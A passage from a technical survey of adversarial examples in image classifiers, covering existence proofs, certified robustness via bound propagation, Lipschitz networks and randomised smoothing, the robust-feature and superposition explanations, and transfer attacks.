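Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular label, required moderately larger changes than untargeted ones. On photographs of vegetable seeds, their mean squared change was on average 3.8 times as large at 64 by 64 pixels and 2.25 times as large at 400 by 400. When the task was to identify which of ten AI generators had made a picture, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 at the lower resolution to 3.9 at the higher. The group suspects numerical error in this case, because the changes were extremely small.

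### Random convolutional networks

Other existence theorems make assumptions about the weights instead of the data. The 2021 proof by Bubeck and colleagues covered fully connected networks, but image classifiers are usually convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples also exist for convolutional networks with random weights, but did not give the shortest possible distance to one or a way to find them.

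*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that, for a convolutional network with two labels and any fixed input $x$, a single gradient step changes the answer with probability at least 0.95 over the random choice of weights. If most input values are not close to zero, the length of the step is $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ up to a constant factor, where $d$ is the number of input values. This is about as short as possible, since a random linear classifier requires a change of the same order.

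The proof sketch rests on three facts, each true with high probability:

- The output at the original input is at most some constant $a$ in size.
- The gradient there has a length of at least $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient's length therefore stays above $2C/3$ throughout that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ moves the output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to change its sign.

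The theorem requires Gaussian random weights, a fixed number of layers, and layer widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for ReLU. Like the 2021 proof, the theorem does not cover trained weights. The 2025 paper cites proofs for trained networks, but they cover only networks with two layers. The random-weight results show that the architecture is vulnerable before training, but they do not establish whether training can remove the vulnerability.

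### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The density assumption fails because nobody controls how photographs are distributed. Random noise does not have this problem, since the experimenter draws it from a known distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used this known distribution to connect errors in noise with adversarial examples.

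Start with a flat decision boundary at distance $d$ from a correctly classified image, as in the earlier estimate for MNIST. The errors beyond it form a half-space, and Gaussian noise moves the image in that direction by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $t$. The error rate in noise is then

$$\mu = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

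With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the inverse normal value is 2.326, so the nearest error is 0.233 away. The noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54, which is about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

Real error regions are not flat, so the argument again uses the isoperimetric inequality, this time for Gaussian noise. Among all error regions that the noise hits with probability $\mu$, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged by a given distance. Enlarging the half-space by $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ raises its probability to exactly one half, so enlarging any other error region by the same distance raises its probability to at least one half. If a classifier has a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy images therefore lie within 0.233 of an error.

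This guarantee applies to the noisy images but not the clean one. Suppose a classifier were wrong on exactly the inputs more than 5.71 from the clean image. About 1% of noisy images would still be errors, but the nearest error to the clean image would be 5.71 away instead of 0.233. The median noisy image would be only about 0.16 from an error, consistent with the theorem.

Trained networks are much closer to the half-space than to this example. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the error nearest the clean image. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of the distances were close to what a flat boundary predicts. One ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of noisy panda pictures for poodles at $\sigma = 0.08$. Under the formula, the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189.

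Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model, however, resisted small changes better but did no better in noise. Several defences that earlier re-tests had broken also failed to improve accuracy in noise, so Ford and colleagues recommend testing accuracy in noise as an easy check on new defences.

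By this formula, keeping the median noisy image at least 0.5 from any error at $\sigma = 0.1$ requires an error rate below 3 in 10 million. In one of the group's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images at $\sigma = 0.15$, but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise.

### Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

Exact verifiers split the problem into many cases to decide whether any allowed change to the input can alter a ReLU network's answer. The problem is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so no known method is fast on every network. Faster verifiers use approximate bounds, and they fail to certify a robust network when those bounds are too loose.

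Interval bound propagation is the simplest of these methods. It starts with the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take and computes the lowest and highest values of every unit, layer by layer. If the true label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no allowed change can alter the answer.

Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can each vary between 0.4 and 0.6. One hidden unit computes $x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $2x_1$, so both range from 0.8 to 1.2. The margin for the correct label is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.3. Interval arithmetic subtracts the second unit's highest value from the first unit's lowest and gets a lower bound of $0.8 - 1.2 + 0.3 = -0.1$, so it can't certify the label. But the margin simplifies to $x_2 - x_1 + 0.3$, which never falls below 0.1. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units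 depending on $x_1$, and such errors build up with depth.

For this reason developers train networks to have tight bounds. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. Surprisingly, training works better with loose interval bounds than with tighter ones, possibly because tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

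The best recent methods combine the two kinds of loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. A second network learns to give attacked images the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean versions, while an interval term in the loss keeps the second network's bounds tight. After training, a slower verifier that combines approximate bounds with case-splitting checks the second network.

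Another approach limits how fast the scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by some distance never moves the list of scores by more than $L$ times that distance. For $\ell_2$ changes, the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{\text{top score} - \text{second score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L} .$$

If a network has Lipschitz constant $L = 1$ and its top score leads by 0.5, no change to the input shorter than 0.35 can alter its answer. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$, but for an ordinary network this product is usually far too large to be useful. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of 1. The certificate then takes only one run of the network.

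### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation gets harder as networks grow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by treating the network as a black box. They start with any base classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

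$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr_{\eta \sim N(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big].$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every $\ell_2$ change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

In practice $p_B$ is replaced by its largest possible value, $1 - p_A$, and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

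The proof asks how badly the vote could go after an attacker moves the image by $\delta$. Many different base classifiers give label $A$ with probability $p_A$ around the original image. The one with the fewest votes for $A$ around the moved image has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, so a half-space is again the extreme case. There the probability of $A$ falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\Big),$$

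which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because for a flat boundary the answer really does change just beyond it.

For a neural network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
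2. Run $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower limit for $p_A$ that is valid with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and $f$ answers "cat" on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. The lower limit for $p_A$ is about 0.989, its inverse normal value is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.57. With 70,000 votes for "cat", the radius would be only 0.13. The maximum radius, from a unanimous vote, is about 0.95, because 100,000 samples are too few to rule out a small share of other answers. Ten times as many samples would raise this maximum only to about 1.09.

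The noise is much larger than the changes the certificate covers. At $\sigma = 0.25$ it moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 14. An ordinary network performs poorly on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy ones. Later methods remove the noise before classification, often with a diffusion model, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some of the remaining errors to the diffusion models' inaccurate noise estimates, and reports higher certified accuracy after training the classifier to be robust to these inaccuracies.

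### Why smoothing does not measure probabilistic robustness

Smoothing uses random samples, but its certificate is a worst-case claim. The vote share $p_A$ is the probability that the base classifier $f$ gives a particular answer under noise. The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, and the guarantee covers every change within that radius, including the one an attacker would choose. The 99.9% confidence level accounts for the chance that the random samples are misleading. It doesn't mean that 0.1% of the changes within the radius cause errors.

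Suppose $f$ gives the right label on 99% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$. The formula of Ford and colleagues implies that at least half of those copies lie within 0.233 of an error by $f$. The same 99% accuracy guarantees that $g$ makes no error within 0.233 of the clean image. That guarantee does not apply if a developer certifies $g$ but deploys $f$.

Even $g$ can only be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the system abstain by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied. The system abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs with 100 samples per prediction, and on 1% with 10,000.

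Any certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and has a certificate for at the stated budget.

### Certified accuracy and what it costs

The table compares certified and attack-based accuracy for the same $\ell_\infty$ budgets. All figures except those in the first row come from Melis and colleagues. SortNet is a Lipschitz network, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

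| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7 | 73.7 | none |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified student | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | not given | 40.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
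| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified student | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified student | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Certified student | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

At the main CIFAR-10 budget, the best certified accuracy is 33 points below the best attack-based accuracy. Loose certification accounts for at most 0.9 points of this gap, because the certified student's true worst-case accuracy lies between 35.8% and 36.7%. Making the student easy to certify lowers its accuracy more. Its teacher, which has the same architecture, is 20 points more accurate on clean images and 5 points more accurate under attack. The rest of the gap probably comes from size and data, because the student has only seven layers and the network with the best attack-based accuracy was trained on far more images.

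The teachers score zero because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the teachers may still have some robustness.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports that Lipschitz methods lead at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For $\ell_2$ budgets, *LipNeXt* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks with up to a billion weights that beat earlier ones on nearly every measure. The exception is CIFAR-10 with a budget of 108/255 (about 0.42), where the older AOL network still leads with 49.0% certified and 71.6% clean accuracy.

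Smoothing made certificates possible for full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a budget of 3, the figures fell to 12% and 44%, because larger radii need more noise. These results are hard to compare with those on the usual benchmark, RobustBench, which allows $\ell_\infty$ changes of four brightness levels. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so a certificate for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 guarantees protection only against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to a third of one level.

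In 2019, a smoothing certificate took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Methods that use diffusion models now lead on ImageNet but require more computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than these but has lower certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying CIFAR-10 images on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, using 10,000 samples per image.

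## Experiments on what networks learn

Existence theorems do not explain why an adversarial example made for one trained network so often works on another. To find out, experimenters have studied the patterns that networks learn from data. They change the training images or a network's capacity to store patterns, then measure how easy the resulting network is to attack.

### Robust and non-robust features

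Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network can rely on patterns too faint for people to see as much as on visible features such as an animal's ears. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial examples work by reversing these faint patterns, which really do predict the label.

They define a feature $f$ as any function from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, its usefulness and its usefulness under attack are

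$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

Both values are positive for a robust feature, whereas a useful but non-robust feature has a positive first value and a negative second one.

Suppose the average brightness of a photograph is 0.3 above the mean for every cat and 0.3 below it for every dog, while one particular pixel is 0.02 above its mean for every cat and 0.02 below it for every dog. After scaling, both features equal +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so each has a usefulness of 1. In a photograph of a cat, an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.03 can lower average brightness to 0.9 and the single pixel to −0.5 on this scale, so the single pixel is a non-robust feature.

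The group also analysed two normally distributed classes, for which the accuracy lost by avoiding non-robust features is easy to calculate. For example, the class averages might lie at ±1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best classifier uses both directions and is 98.7% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.12 from each class average. Using only the first direction increases that distance to 1 but lowers accuracy to 84.1%.

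The definition of non-robust features also covers features that are non-robust only because they add a useless, sensitive pattern to a useful, robust one. Goh (2019) built such features in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*.

### Filtering the training images

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 as a filter. For each training image, they picked a second image at random and altered its pixels until it produced the same response in the network's last hidden layer as the first image. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Any pattern that the robust network did not use came from the random image, so it had no connection with the label.

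They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The last two columns give accuracy under attack for two $\ell_2$ budgets.

| Training images | Training method | Clean (%) | Budget 0.25 (%) | Budget 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
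| Filtered by a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Filtered by an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training gave some robustness with one filtered set and almost none with the other, so the training method cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. But the robustness is modest. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust set, tested with AutoAttack, and found accuracy of 18.9% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and, in one test, 12.4% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

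### Learning from images with apparently wrong labels

The best-known experiment of Ilyas and colleagues had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give every training image a target label, either at random or by moving to the next label on the list, so that all cats become "deer".
3. Run 100 steps of PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 to make the network give the target label.
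4. Store the altered image with the target label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

Every label in the second version of this training set would look wrong to a person, with cats labelled "deer", for example. Yet the new network trained on it classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the target labels were random, the network classified 63.3% correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 64.4% and 87.9% respectively.

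The version with shifted labels is the stricter test, because a network that learned the visible shapes would call every cat in the test set a deer and misclassify every image. The trained network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test images. The small changes cannot have replaced the cat's shape with a deer's, so the information about real deer must have come from the changes.

A control experiment supports this reading. When the group used a robust network to make the changes, a new network trained on the changed images gave 5.8% of test images their true label and 65.5% the shifted label.

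### Why adversarial examples transfer

Two networks that learn from the same kind of images are likely to pick up many of the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses those features will then fool both. This would explain why adversarial changes still transferred between two networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment covered just five designs.

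In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that do not transfer. The attack moved each image towards a wrong label on one network while keeping the original label on ten others. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images. The table shows results for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Result (%) | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
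| Success on the attacked network | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| True labels after training on the altered images | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Shifted labels after training on the altered images | 40.4 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran made adversarial images that fool one network, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the target class. Nakkiran calls these images bugs, meaning that they result from faults in one classifier rather than patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes "adversarial bugs" from examples that use non-robust features.

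In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens their account of transfer, since the same change to the attack removed both the transfer and the learning. That seems right, but they also wrote that networks trained on shifted-label images rely more on the non-robust features than on the robust ones, which does not hold for every attack. In the PGD column above, the networks predict the shifted label more often than the true one.

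### Other objections to the experiments

The random-label set leaks some label information through visible features. If cat pictures get random labels, their visible features no longer predict anything, and even a slight push towards the target label can make those features useful again. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on normal test images was 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the shifted-label set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak may be a larger share than Goh states. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the leak exists and said it was one reason for making the shifted-label set.

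Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that networks can learn from mislabelled images without altered pixels. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to relabel the training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace explained this as distillation, in which the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothes as digits, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels read 91% of real digits correctly.

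Engstrom and colleagues answered that this restates their own hypothesis. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog", a new network trained on that label learns to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. They also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's images match the attacked network's answers, yet a new network learns nothing useful from them. Wallace's result does show that learning from wrong labels is not by itself proof of adversarial features. Most of the evidence for them comes from the comparisons with the robust network's images and with Nakkiran's.

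Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.9 on this task. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through its 10,000 training images, but once it had been trained to fit nearly all of them, including the mislabelled ones, changes of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image.

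Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary supervised training. They trained networks without labels by matching two altered views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise, then trained a simple classifier on top to predict the labels. On CIFAR-10, training on images filtered by a robust network kept at least 79% of the accuracy that training on normal images gave, whichever method they used. With images filtered by an ordinary network, the lowest figure was 31%. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even for the same design.

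Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The 31% figure may overstate this, because these images mostly show something unrelated to the label, and nothing in training without labels favours the faint pattern that corresponds to it. The poor transfer is better evidence because those networks were trained on normal images.

### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

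Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns in the data but not how a network stores them. Each hidden layer produces a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with $m$ numbers has at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more than $m$ features by using directions that are not all at right angles. The features then interfere with one another, but this does little harm if few are active at once.

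For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \Big(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big), \qquad v_3 = \Big(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big).$$

The layer stores the strengths $a_1, a_2, a_3$ as the sum $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$. To read the first feature back, the network multiplies $h$ by $v_1$:

$$v_1 \cdot h = a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2 - \tfrac12 a_3 .$$

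If the first feature has strength 0.8 and the others are absent, the first reading is 0.8 and the other two are −0.4. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly.

Suppose a feature counts as present when its reading is above 0.5, and an attacker can change each strength by up to 0.2. If every feature had its own dimension, the attacker could lower the first reading only to 0.6. With shared dimensions, the attacker can lower $a_1$ to 0.6 and also raise $a_2$ and $a_3$ to 0.2. The reading then falls to 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the feature is classified as absent although its true strength is still above 0.5.

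The harm depends on what the network does with the readings. If it only picked the strongest of the three features, this attack would fail, because the gap between any two readings is 1.5 times the gap between the true strengths. Less regular arrangements lack this protection.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extends this experiment with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct the input. Rarer features encourage more superposition, so Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active, from 10% to 100% of inputs, across 30 networks. They measured how much an attack of 10% of the average input length raised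 the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features had settled into opposite pairs.

They also tried the reverse, training similar networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks had less superposition and were less vulnerable. They were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

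Nobody can yet directly set the level of superposition in a full-size image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to reconstruct a layer's output from a few active features at a time. The reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as clean images, while FGSM images activated hardly more than clean ones.

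The experiments on small networks give causal evidence, though making features rarer also changes the data being attacked. The ResNet18 evidence is weaker. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it relies on a different proxy for superposition than the small-network experiments. Adversarial training might also make a layer's output easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to superposition.

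Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got mixed results with another measure. They used a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share $p_i$ of a layer's total activity, and computed the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

If eight features have equal shares, $F$ is 8, so a layer of four neurons has two features per neuron. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per neuron for hard tasks or small networks, but raised it for easy tasks and networks with spare capacity. The ResNet18 result fits the first pattern, since ImageNet is a hard task for a network of that size. But if a network can gain features while becoming more robust, reducing superposition is not the only way to improve robustness.

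### Interference and the direction of attacks

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study first released in October 2025, predicted the attack from the stored directions. Their small linear network adds up evidence for $k$ classes and must pass it through $m$ hidden units. If $W$ maps the input to the hidden units and $w_i$ is the direction that the network reads for class $i$, the best $\ell_2$ change from class $s$ to class $t$ satisfies

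$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

PGD attacks matched this formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. But PGD should nearly match it whether or not features overlap, because in a linear network the formula's direction is the gradient of the gap between the two scores.

Removing the superposition is a better test. With as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attacks at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. With a fixed number of hidden units, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose.

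The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer. Rotating all the stored directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, so an attack should transfer between networks whose features have the same angles between them. Stevinson and colleagues controlled these angles through correlations in the training data. When inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged seven classes in two dimensions in different ways, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. A pattern of correlations across all classes forced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

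They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they compared the change in the scores of uninvolved classes with the change predicted from overlaps in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

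Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Their figures show that overlap between classes in the last layer explains little about attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which have enough dimensions for ten classes but are still easy to attack. Overlap in earlier layers may explain more.

### Adversarial training and the loss of features

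In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi tried to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces superposition. The experiments use the same design as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and called them robust, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped no features at the two highest levels.

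This is good evidence that adversarial training caused the loss, because the data were the same and only the training differed. The evidence for the other links is weaker:

- Weak features are also cheap to lose. Losing one adds roughly 1/900 as much squared error as losing a strong one, so the experiment cannot tell fragility from unimportance.
- The attack budget was about 1, several times the largest value a weak feature could take. Almost any network would do better to ignore such features.
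- Elimadi measures superposition by the total squared weights per hidden unit. Dropping a feature sets its weights to nearly zero, so the measure tends to fall by arithmetic.
- Elimadi chose the four levels of rarity because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there.

No experiment tested whether robustness changes when a network is forced to keep its weak features during adversarial training, or when those features are removed without adversarial training. The proposed link between non-robust features and superposition is therefore plausible for these small networks but untested in image classifiers.

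### Whether adversarial images sway people

Experiments can test whether non-robust features are invisible to people, as they are supposed to be. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images that fooled ten networks at once, with changes of up to 32 brightness levels. They showed each image for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes on these images than on the originals or on images to which the same change had been added upside down, so a general loss of quality does not explain the effect. When the image showed neither option, people tended to choose the label the attack had targeted.

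In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of one photograph side by side, each altered towards a different label, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels.

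These results suggest that people can at least partly perceive some of the patterns that attacks use. They do not mean that adversarial images fool people as they fool networks, because a forced choice can reveal a slight leaning in someone who would still name the object correctly. The effect also differs from people's errors on images that defeat the best robust model, since the change to those images often destroys the visible object.

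### Where the explanations conflict

Better training on more data should remove adversarial examples that are only bugs, and it does for Nakkiran's black and white squares. But the shifted-label experiment counts against bugs as a general explanation, because patterns that help on new images are not products of overfitting. The experiment also counts against Tanay and Griffin's view that tilted boundaries come from overfitting.

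Both remaining accounts attribute transfer to something networks share, either the patterns they use or the angles at which they store them. Li and colleagues found poor transfer between training methods, which both accounts can accommodate but neither predicted.

Ilyas and colleagues hold that a feature's fragility depends on the data and the attacker's budget, so a network has to give up non-robust features to become robust, and may lose accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues hold that it also depends on how the network stores the feature. The same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile in one that does not. Giving a network more room to store features could then make it robust without losing any of them, as it did in their small networks.

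To decide between them, researchers would have to change how an image classifier stores its features while keeping the data and clean accuracy fixed, then measure the size of the smallest successful attack. The narrow layers in the vision transformers come closest to this test, but they also cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 59%.

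## Experiments on overfitting in attacks and defences

Nakkiran's attack produced images that fooled one network and almost no others. That is an extreme case of overfitting, which normally means that a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Papers on adversarial examples use the word for at least four problems:

- An attack can fit its source model, so the altered images fail against other models.
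- A defence can fit the attack used in training and fail against a stronger one within the same budget.
- A defence can fit its training images, so robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues.
- A defence can fit one norm or budget and fail when an attacker may change the image in some other way.

### Attacks that fit their source model

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit many images, whereas a transfer attack adjusts an image to fool a set of source models, often only one.

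A more thorough search can therefore make transfer worse, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. They chose 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their networks classified correctly, allowed changes of up to 15 brightness levels, and computed the attacks below on Inception-v3. Iterative FGSM is PGD without the random start. The figures are the percentages of attacked images that each network misclassified.

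| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| Iterative, random resizing | 99.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 5.5 |
| Iterative, momentum | 99.9 | 36.6 | 27.5 | 8.9 |
| Iterative, both | 99.9 | 63.9 | 47.9 | 14.3 |

Taking many steps instead of one made the attack succeed almost every time on the source network but less often on every other network. Xie and colleagues explain this as overfitting to the source's weights. Part of the drop on other networks may simply come from smaller perturbations, because FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, while an iterative attack moves a pixel less if its steps change direction.

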